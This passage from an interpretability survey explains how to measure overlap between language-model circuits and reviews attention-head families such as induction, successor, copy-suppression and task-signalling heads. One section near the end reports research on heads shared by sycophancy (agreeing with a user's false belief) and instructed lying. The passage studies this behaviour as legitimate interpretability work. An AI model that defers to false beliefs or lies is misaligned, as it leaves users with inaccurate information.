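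By the same calculation, Greater-Than and the colour task share four heads where chance predicts 0.7, or about six times as many. Relative to chance, this apparently low overlap is about the same as Pandey found for unrelated tasks, although Pandey used a different model and ranked heads differently. The name and colour tasks share 25 heads, about 12 times as many as chance predicts and close to the maximum of 13 times for circuits of this size.

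Multiples of chance can also mislead, because they grow with model size. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey compared the top 72 of 5,120 heads and found 57 in common. That is 56 times chance, compared with 12 times in Gemma-2-2B, even though Llama's shared fraction is lower (79% against 87%). Pandey therefore reports the fraction as well.

### Where does a circuit end?

Every component has some effect on the output, so a researcher has to decide how large an effect must be for a component to count as part of the circuit. Merullo and colleagues used the top 2% of heads at each stage because this was the lowest cut-off that included all the heads they considered part of either circuit. They acknowledge that the field has no well-defined criterion for membership and that they cannot say exactly how similar two circuits are.

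A small change in the cut-off for including heads can matter. If a slightly looser cut-off added five different heads to each circuit, the overlap between the name and colour circuits would fall from 78% to 60%. If it added the same five heads to both, the overlap would rise to 81%. On World Capitals, two more of the colour task's mover heads, 15.14 and 17.4, also contribute to naming the capital, but too little for Merullo and colleagues to include them. Including them would raise the number of shared heads from four to six.

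Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. If two random circuits each contain a fraction $q$ of the model's components, their expected Jaccard index is approximately

$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

The intersection over union expected by chance is about 1% for two circuits that each contain 2% of the model, 5% for circuits that contain 10%, and 33% for circuits that contain half. An overlap of 30% would be far above chance for the smallest of these circuits, but it would be no evidence of reuse for the largest, where it is slightly below chance.

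Some methods use two thresholds. Li and Subramani first take the highest-scoring 10% of components for each prompt, then keep those that recur in at least half of the prompts. Under their main attribution method, the resulting task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt. When they kept only components that recurred in every prompt, average coverage fell to 38.5%. The stricter circuit is more certain to matter for the task, but it omits most of what the model uses on a given prompt.

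The overlap also depends on whether one counts nodes (components) or edges (connections). If one circuit consists of the connections A→C and B→D, and another of A→D and B→C, they share all four nodes but no edges. Hanna and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in GPT-2 small. All pairs of tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, but most had an edge overlap of only 0.05 to 0.15. Variants of Greater-Than, which should share a mechanism, reached 0.6 for nodes and about 0.4 for edges. Edge overlap therefore separates related tasks from unrelated ones better, but its values look low to anyone used to node overlap. Counting single neurons instead of whole MLP blocks can reduce the overlap almost to zero.

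### Running one task on another task's circuit

The Jaccard index gives every component equal weight, although losing one connection may be harmless and losing another fatal. Cross-task faithfulness measures instead how well the circuit for task B can perform task A. The test is the same as for ordinary faithfulness on task A, except that the edges left intact are those of B's circuit. The score is

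$$F(B \to A) = \frac{m_{B \to A} - b'_A}{b_A - b'_A}$$

where $m_{B \to A}$ is the performance on task A with only B's circuit intact, and $b_A$ and $b'_A$ are the whole model's performance on A's clean and corrupted prompts.

For example, Hanna and colleagues studied the Capital-Country task, in which GPT-2 small completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". The corrupted prompt names a different capital, such as Brasilia. The average logit difference in favour of the right country is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. Suppose it is 3.00 when only another task's circuit is intact. The cross-task faithfulness is then (3.00 + 6.72)/(6.12 + 6.72) = 0.76.

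Intermediate faithfulness scores are easy to misread. In the Albania–Brazil example, a logit difference of zero means that the model has no preference between the two countries, but it still gives a faithfulness of 0.52. In the name task, Hanna and colleagues used corrupted prompts with a third name, which leave the two candidates about equally likely, so a logit difference of zero gives a faithfulness of about zero. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the model clearly prefers the right answer in the name task but has almost no preference in the Albania–Brazil example.

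Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks, using the smallest circuit they had found for each task that reached a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Node overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. But much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits that share almost nothing rarely work on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap predicted little about cross-task faithfulness. The circuits for Capital-Country and Hypernymy (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, while the Capital-Country circuit achieved only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than had a similar overlap of 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task.

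A symmetric measure cannot predict two different scores for the same pair. The scores probably differ because the Hypernymy circuit is much larger, so it contains more of what other tasks need. Hanna and colleagues tried to capture this with recall, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. Recall did reflect the Hypernymy circuit's broader coverage, but it also suggested similarities that faithfulness did not support, such as one between Hypernymy and Greater-Than.

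In a more extreme case, involving a single task, Hanna and colleagues found the smallest circuit from attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the manually identified name circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%. Evidently, a few missing connections can disable a circuit that looks almost complete.

Low overlap can also mislead. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten language and arithmetic tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Edge overlap was low for most pairs of tasks, but cross-task faithfulness varied much more and sometimes suggested a relationship that the overlap did not. They think a few important edges may support several tasks, in which case a low Jaccard index is not good evidence that the tasks are independent.

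Cross-task faithfulness also depends on circuit size. When Kisako and colleagues gave every task the top 2.5% of edges, a circuit for spelling out an arithmetic expression in words could also do some of the calculation. This transfer was weaker when each task had only the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own prompts, probably because the fixed size had given the easy spelling task more edges than it needed. Their main result, a separation between language and arithmetic, held under both definitions of a circuit and with the top 5% of edges.

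Researchers, including Hanna and colleagues, often divide the borrowed circuit's faithfulness on task A by that of task A's own circuit, so a borrowed circuit that does as well as the original scores 1. This ratio can be high even when both circuits are poor. For example, a borrowed circuit with a faithfulness of 0.15 scores 0.75 if the original's faithfulness is 0.20. Kisako and colleagues therefore also report the undivided scores.

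### How stable are these scores?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to insert
- at which token positions to insert it
- whether to remove clean information or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

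One study compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices about how to ablate. It then rescored Wang and colleagues' name circuit, which had a published faithfulness of 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, to a median well over 100% when the ablation respected the token positions specified in the circuit. Inserting activations from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

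A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing by the whole model's result. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On the name circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores, and that some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Hanna and colleagues average first, whereas the formula that Kisako and colleagues use averages the ratios, so their scores are not directly comparable.

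The ablation method can also change which components belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program for calculating the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Patching from another input replaces it with identical information, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation should therefore increase the measured overlap between unrelated tasks, because it adds general-purpose parts like this one to every circuit. Patching can instead miss parts that two tasks share.

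Circuits also change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of prompts and searched for the circuit again each time. They tested three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits for the same task in the same model had an average edge overlap of only 0.561. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an average overlap of 0.799.

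Changing the search settings had a greater effect. In one version of Llama, some settings produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.07 to 0.09 with a typical circuit for the same task. Part of this instability comes from the circuits' small size. Those for the name task had between three and 12 edges, so replacing a few was enough to change most of the circuit. They also reproduced the full model poorly, with outputs that differed from its own on at least 69% of prompts. Li and Subramani found that changing the attribution method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does.

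The overlap between circuits found from two samples of the same task sets a practical ceiling for comparisons between tasks. If that overlap is 0.56, a value of 0.5 between two different tasks is almost as high as the method can detect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies this check to tasks in which a model rates text. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of these tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the data for one task overlapped at least as much, so the differences between tasks may be partly sampling noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides another reference point, with average edge overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task.

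Better search methods may raise this ceiling. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG, and comparably faithful. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe EAP-IG circuits as already highly stable, which seems to conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues. Some of the difference may arise because the toolkit scores nodes or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compare edges.

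### What should a report of overlap state?

Seth and colleagues' toolkit runs six diagnostics and compares circuits with matched baselines, since a single faithfulness score depends so heavily on the ablation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which compares circuits for detecting repeats in protein sequences, is a good example of fuller reporting. It gives the Jaccard index, recall to allow for differences in size, and cross-task faithfulness, and repeats the comparison on five random subsets of the data. A careful report would include:

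- **Counts.** The size of each circuit and the number of shared components allow readers to calculate any of the ratios themselves.
- **Boundaries.** The report should specify whether it counts heads, MLP blocks, neurons or edges, how it selected them, and how the overlap changes at other thresholds.
- **Baselines.** Random circuits should match the real ones in size, layer and type of component. An unrelated task shows how much overlap comes from generally important components, and two halves of the same task's data show how much overlap is attainable.
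- **Stability.** Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
- **Faithfulness in both directions.** Readers need the scores before and after any division by the original circuit's score, the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts, and the six choices that Miller and colleagues list.

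## Which attention heads recur across many tasks?

Comparing circuits two at a time is slow and reveals little about how general the shared heads are. Researchers can instead work out a rule for what one head does and test it on text unrelated to the task where they first noticed the head. This kind of work has made four families of heads well known, but the evidence for them is uneven because some comes from ordinary text and some from a few prompt templates.

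| Family | What the heads read | What they write | Text behind the main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, with previous-token heads | An earlier occurrence of the current token | The token that followed it | Random tokens in dozens of models, and ordinary text in small ones |
| Successor heads | An item from an ordered list, such as "Monday" | The next item | Bare lists and short templates, with some ordinary text |
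| Copy-suppression heads | An earlier token that the model is about to predict | A lower logit for that token | Ordinary web text, mostly for one head in GPT-2 Small |
| Task heads | The examples or instructions in the prompt | A signal for the task | Templates for a few dozen short tasks |

### Induction and previous-token heads

An induction head raises the probability of "sat" after the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this. As in the name circuit, a previous-token head first records, at the position of "sat", that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "sat" and raises its logit.

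The head finds "sat" by the word before it, so "sat" itself has almost no effect on where the head attends and only determines what the head copies. The rule therefore works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

The standard test for induction heads, a repeated sequence of random tokens, relies on this generality, because familiar phrases cannot help. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) uses 32 random tokens followed by the same 32. The score of a head is its average attention from each token in the second half to the token after that token's first occurrence:

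$$s_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=33}^{64} P_{i,\,i-31}$$

Here $P_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Heads meet these conditions to varying degrees, but one group scores far above the rest.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer. An induction head needs at least two layers because it uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* maps the induction heads in about 40 open models. Both studies used repeated random tokens to identify the heads.

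Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for the link between the two kinds of head in the weights alone, which avoids any choice of prompt. Each head in GPT-2 Small writes into a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and reads its keys from another. The overlap between the output subspace of one head and the key subspace of a later head is

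$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces. The result is 64 if they are identical and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Previous-token heads such as 4.11 had high scores with induction heads, as the two-step account predicts. But 4.11 also had high scores with many other heads, so the model probably uses information about the previous token for more than induction. The weights only show which heads could communicate, not which do so on a given text.

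Two models can also both have induction heads without having the same circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head attends from the second "cat" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one to find "sat". The earlier head is more like the duplicate-token heads in the name task than a previous-token head.

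Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that attends from a word in one language to the word that should come next in an earlier translation. Another matched invented categories, such as a month followed by an animal. After "January bird", it attended mainly to the label that followed "April fish", not the one that followed "grey bird". On a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens, so exact copying may be a special case of finding something similar and predicting what came after it. However, these examples are hand-picked, and the researchers could not explain from the weights how the heads match meanings.

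The heads in this family also differ from one another. When the current token has appeared several times before with different tokens after it, an induction head has to divide its attention among those tokens. Saanum and Schulz (2025) found in *Not all induction heads are created equal* that the induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B divide their attention in different ways, and that how they divide it also depends on the context.

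Previous-token heads can be mistaken for more specialised heads. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads in small Pythia models that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "She liked the marinated lamb". Since the clarifying word always came just before the noun, a previous-token head would behave in the same way. The researchers therefore measured how much each head attended to previous tokens in general, separated the two words with a phrase such as "kind of", and tried clarifying words of a different part of speech. The heads in the 14-million-parameter model were not very robust to these changes. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were more robust, so they may do more than attend to the previous token.

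### How much in-context learning does induction explain?

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to improve its later predictions, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, where loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction easier to learn, the ability appeared earlier, and models with only one layer developed it too.

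Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP blocks eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Removing them from small models with MLP blocks also reduced in-context learning, but the evidence that induction accounts for most of the ability was weaker. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their largest models, so they had only indirect support for their hypothesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models.

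*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* provides ablation results for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbours, such as "apple bird milk sand". After about 1,000 words, the model assigned about 90% of its probability to neighbours of the current word. Its internal vectors for the words also came to resemble the grid, which earlier researchers took as a sign that the model had built a map and was using it.

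Induction is a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be its neighbour, so copying one of those words always gives a valid answer. The researchers ranked the model's 1,024 heads with the random-token test and replaced the output of the top ones with zeros.

| Heads removed | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
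| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

A model that guessed evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20, so even the largest ablations left some ability intact. With the top induction heads ablated, the model continued to improve as the walk got longer, but it stopped improving when the top previous-token heads were ablated instead. One possible reason is that weaker induction heads can compensate for the loss of the strongest ones, but all induction heads need information about previous tokens.

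The previous-token heads also seem to cause the grid pattern. They mix each word's vector with the previous word's, and the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. When the researchers gave the words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, a grid appeared after one step. In the model, removing the previous-token heads disrupted the pattern, but removing the top induction heads did not.

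Copying word pairs is enough to solve the grid task, but many few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains a few solved examples, require answers that are not in the prompt. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model needs induction to learn such tasks. They trained two models with about a billion parameters each. For one of them, they excluded from the loss every token that induction could have predicted (31.7% of the training text), so training did little to reward copying.

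On repeated random tokens, the modified model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever put more than 80% of its attention on the right token, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. But it learned tasks such as naming a country's capital at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. When the solved examples never contained the correct answer, it did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference between the models was statistically significant. Part of the ordinary model's score had apparently come from copying answers from the examples.

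This result also casts doubt on the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used. By that measure, the model with little copying seemed to get worse at in-context learning during training, even though it was learning the few-shot tasks. On tokens that copying could not predict, the two models showed no significant difference, and the ordinary model had no sudden improvement. The measure therefore mostly reflects exact copying, for which induction heads are clearly important, and is a poor guide to few-shot learning in general. Sahin and colleagues reduced induction without eliminating it, so a small amount may still help.

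### Successor heads

A successor head reads an item from an ordered list and raises the logit of the next one. Gould, Ho and colleagues first studied prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" in *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small*, and found that two heads were mostly responsible for predicting the next day. The finding extended to months and numbers. Their later paper, *Successor Heads* (2023), found heads of this kind in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

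Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a replication in an 18-layer model, which the researchers present as preliminary. They collected numerals, Roman numerals, number words, letters, days and months. For each item, they took its vector after the first MLP block, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and checked which item across all the lists got the highest logit. The top-scoring item was the correct successor for about 80% of items with the best head and about 60% with the second-best.

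The best head's errors suggest that it moves one step along an order without fully keeping track of which list it is in. Given "1", it favoured "2" but also raised the scores of "two", "second" and "February". The researchers broke down the behaviour of all the heads into common patterns. One pattern advanced the position, mostly whatever the list was, while others favoured a whole list regardless of position. This fits the finding in *Successor Heads* that the model represents an item's place in the order separately from the list it belongs to, and it explains why one head can handle days, months and numbers.

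A test on the weights shows what a head would write if it attended to "Monday", but the head might never attend to it. Anthropic therefore also ran the model on complete sequences, such as "1 2 3 4 5", and replaced each head's output with its average. The three heads that scored highest on the weight test had the largest, third-largest and fifth-largest effects on the logit of the correct successor. The second- and fourth-largest effects came from heads in earlier layers, which may prepare information for the successor heads or for later MLP blocks. Attribution patching ranked the same head first but otherwise agreed poorly with the other methods.

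Counting sequences and weekday prompts cover a narrow range of text, and Anthropic left open whether the heads also contribute to numbered lists, years or phrases such as "The next day, Tuesday". *Successor Heads* examined ordinary text from the Pile, a large and varied collection of documents, and found that a successor head in Pythia also helped to complete acronyms. Successor heads are general in the sense that they apply the same rule to many ordered lists, but stepping through lists may be only one of several functions of such a head.

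### Copy-suppression heads

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of "Mary" in the name task because it suppresses any token that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and tested it on ordinary text and in the head's weights.

They first checked the rule on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. Half of the head's benefit to the model came from the 5% of predictions that it affected most. In a sample of those predictions, 80% met the researchers' conditions for every part of the rule. In one example, the text mentions "Adobe users" and later continues "easy-to-guess Adobe". The model tends to predict "Adobe" again, and suppressing that prediction makes the actual next word, "passwords", more likely.

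The head's weights also fit the rule. McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query that represented the prediction of a single token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was that same token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. The head can therefore suppress most tokens, not only names.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour the rule explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From what the head wrote about each of these tokens, they kept only the part that lowered that token's own logit. They then compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, and did the same after replacing the head's whole direct effect with an average. The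 share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention left 95.2% of the effect in place, while restricting only the output left 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour lies in what the head writes. The rule did better where the head mattered most, with 88.1% in the top 1% of predictions.

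This is much stronger evidence of a general role than an appearance in two or three circuits, because the test covers whatever occurs in ordinary text. The same rule also explains two roles of head 10.7 that had seemed separate. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that do the opposite of induction and lower the probability of the token that followed last time. Head 10.7 does this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small on random repeated tokens, and it also suppresses names the most in the name task.

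Removing a copy-suppression head often has less effect than expected. If head 10.7 is missing, the token it would have suppressed remains a strong prediction, so head 11.10 suppresses it instead. Removing the mover heads in the name task also understates their importance, because later heads compensate. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, since they had less to suppress once the mover heads were gone.

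There is less evidence for other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that matched the rule best were among the three with the most negative effects in the name task. Some Pythia models contain weaker examples. Even for head 10.7, the rule does not predict exactly when or how strongly it will act.

### Heads that signal the task

The prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" never mentions capitals, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a signal for the task, which they call a function vector. To extract it, they identified the heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot tasks and added up the average outputs of these heads on prompts for one task:

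$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h^{\,\text{task}}$$

When the researchers added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of an unrelated prompt, the model often performed the task, even without examples. The vector often contained information about the type of output, such as names of cities, but that information alone was not enough to reproduce its effect, so the vector must be more than a list of likely answers. Adding together vectors for different tasks sometimes made the model perform a combination of those tasks.

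The same set of heads $H$ can serve many tasks, although it produces a different vector for each. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction makes function vectors easier to learn. But function-vector heads still formed in the model that Sahin and colleagues trained in a way that discouraged copying, and they remained important for its few-shot performance. Even if induction helps these heads form, they can apparently form with much less of it.

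Different selection methods pick out different heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads with the largest causal effect on a task with those whose signal for the task stays most similar across formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. The two top-20 lists had almost no heads in common. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, divides function-vector heads by role into writers and cancellers.

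*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* cites earlier research which found that mostly different heads produce function vectors when a prompt gives instructions than when it gives examples. To find a signal common to both styles, the paper projects each head's output onto the model's vocabulary, which shows the words that the output makes more likely. For some heads, these words name the task. The paper calls a head a lexical task head if one of its top ten words describes the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

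In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 writes words such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital, whether the prompt contains a direct request or only examples. It writes "companies" when the task is to name the company behind a product. Head 13.22 writes "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals. Each head has one general role, indicating the task, but its output changes with the task.

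On average, instructions and examples for the same task shared 73% of their lexical task heads. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, also shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. To test whether shared heads send the same signal, the researchers inserted the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had a similar effect on the model's ability to name the capital. Outputs from a currency prompt, "The currency used in Japan is", did not, although the capital and currency tasks share some of these heads. A circuit comparison would count those heads as shared, even though their outputs for one task cannot replace their outputs for the other.

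The heads affect the answer indirectly, by influencing later retrieval heads that extract "Tokyo" from the model's stored information about Japan. When the researchers amplified the task signal, more retrieval heads produced the right answer. Some errors arise when the signal is weak or divided. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second example could illustrate either a product's maker or its country. Such prompts activated the maker heads less and the country heads more, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge".

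Most of these experiments strengthen the heads instead of removing them, so they show that the signal can help, but not that it is always necessary. Restoring the signal recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other components must also convey what the task is. The experiments covered 13 models, mainly on 17 simple tasks, plus a few two-step questions and a coding test. Moderately amplifying the "Python" heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, while amplifying them too much made it repeat the word "Python".

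All these tasks have short names, and the researchers chose which words counted as describing each one. Nobody has yet tested lexical task heads across ordinary text the way McDougall and colleagues tested head 10.7. The method would also miss any head that signals the task in a form that does not translate into words.

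## Do connected groups of components recur, or only single heads?

Two tasks can share a head even if different later heads use its output in each task. Finding the same heads in both tasks therefore does not show that the tasks share any larger mechanism.

A recurring connection between heads is stronger evidence of reuse than a single recurring head, partly because it is less likely to be a coincidence. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs in which one head can pass information to another in a later layer. A recurring connection also lets researchers predict how changing one head will affect another in a second task, which they can't do from a list of shared heads alone.

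### Tracing the same connections in several tasks

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three tasks in which GPT-2 Small must predict the next item in a sequence. In one, a typical prompt gives three people's birth months as February, March and April, then names a fourth person, so the model should answer "May". The other two tasks use the same sentences with numerals or number words from one to twelve instead of months. The corrupted prompts contained random items of the same type, such as "8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3", so patching picked up information about the order rather than the presence of numbers.

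The researchers removed components one at a time, sweeping from the last layer to the first and back, and kept a component only if removing it lowered performance below 80% of the full model's. They measured performance as the logit difference between the next item and the last one in the prompt. They then used path patching to find which of the remaining components affected each other.

The circuits for numerals, number words and months contained 23 different heads, eight of which were in all three. The heads in the numeral and number-word circuits had a Jaccard index of 65%, compared with 42% for numerals and months and 45% for number words and months. All three circuits contained the same chain, in which head 4.4 feeds heads 7.11 and 9.1, and 7.11 feeds 9.1. Removing any of these three heads, or the duplicate-token head 0.1, from any of the circuits considerably worsened its performance.

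| Head removed from the circuit | Loss on numerals | Loss on number words | Loss on months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4.4 attends from each item to earlier items of the same type, but only if they are in order. When Lan and colleagues mixed ordered months with scrambled numerals in one prompt, the months attended to each other and the numerals did not. Head 7.11 then seems to move information about the sequence to the last token, where head 9.1, a successor head, attends to the most recent item. The MLP block in layer 9 probably contributes most to finding the next item. When the researchers translated the residual stream into token scores after each layer, the top prediction changed from the last item to the next one at this block in 91% to over 99% of prompts, depending on the task.

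The chain works somewhat differently in each task. The weights of head 9.1 turn a numeral into the next numeral 87% of the time, but they do not turn a month into the next month. For "August", the head promotes "eighth" and "ninth". It may supply a position in the order that later components convert into a month. Removing the head from the otherwise intact model reduces performance by 44% on months but only 9% on numerals, perhaps because the model has more backups for numerals.

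Using the same sentences for all three tasks makes the circuits easier to compare, but it may also account for some of the overlap. Lan and colleagues think head 0.1 responds to the repeated words in their sentences and has no particular role in counting. They also suggest head 7.11 may detect the place in the repeated pattern where the next item belongs. Giving each task its own sentences would show how much of the chain depends on the shared wording.

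The search in Llama-2-7B covered individual heads but not the connections between them. Two of the three most important heads behaved much like heads 4.4 and 9.1. Removing all three made the model fail on 37% of questions such as which month it will be nine months after August, compared with 13% when three random heads were removed. This test used only 43 questions, but none resembled the original sentences.

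Pandey traced connections in larger models and across tasks with less similar wording: agreeing with a user's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy, and evaluating a statement as true or false. Pandey split 400 pairs of trivia items into two halves, one for each task, so heads that respond to particular facts could not create an overlap. The score of each head $h$ was

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O^{h}\left(\bar{v}_h^{+} - \bar{v}_h^{-}\right)\right\rVert_2$$

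where $\bar{v}_h^{+}$ and $\bar{v}_h^{-}$ are the head's average value outputs in the two conditions, false and true claims, and $W_O^h$ is its output matrix. The score is therefore the size of the change in what the head writes. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $K = \lceil\sqrt{N}\,\rceil$ for each task, because two random lists of that length have about one head in common ($K^2/N \approx 1$) whatever the size of the model.

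In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads (median 67%). The overlap remained far above chance in all eight models for which Pandey shuffled heads only within their layers.

Path patching in Gemma-2-2B then measured the effect of 275 connections on each task, and the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.993. Pandey added a third task, in which the prompt instructs the model to lie. Across the 216 connections common to all three tasks, the correlations were between 0.973 and 0.996. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from a different company, they were at least 0.988.

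These correlations are high, but they cover only the 216 connections found in all three circuits. They show that shared connections have similar relative strengths, not that the tasks share most of their connections. Only six of the top 15 heads for instructed lying were also in the top 15 for sycophancy. A few very strong connections can also produce a high correlation even if the weaker ones differ.

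Removing the shared heads from Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on true-or-false statements, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. If both original tasks depended on one mechanism, removing the heads should have damaged both. The model apparently has another way to evaluate an isolated statement, even though the shared heads also respond to its truth. The same test on Qwen3-8B is less informative because the model's accuracy was 50% both before and after the removal, no better than guessing.

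In the 70-billion-parameter models, the shared heads were sufficient but not uniquely necessary. Patching their clean activations into a corrupted run restored the original behaviour, while patching random heads with equally large outputs did almost nothing. But replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages no longer had the effect it had in Mistral-7B, so other heads can probably provide the same signal, even though the shared heads are at the top of both rankings. Tracing connections between heads required too much computation at this size, so Pandey measured only the heads' direct effects on the output. The evidence for shared connections therefore covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters.

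The group also persisted despite a large change in behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, did so 3.5% of the time. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

### Running and combining circuits

If a connected group of components has the same function in several tasks, the circuit for one task should be able to perform another at least partly. Lan and colleagues tested this on their three sequence tasks, using the name circuit as a control. They scored each circuit by its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

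| Circuit left intact | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Name task | −7% | −16% | −9% |

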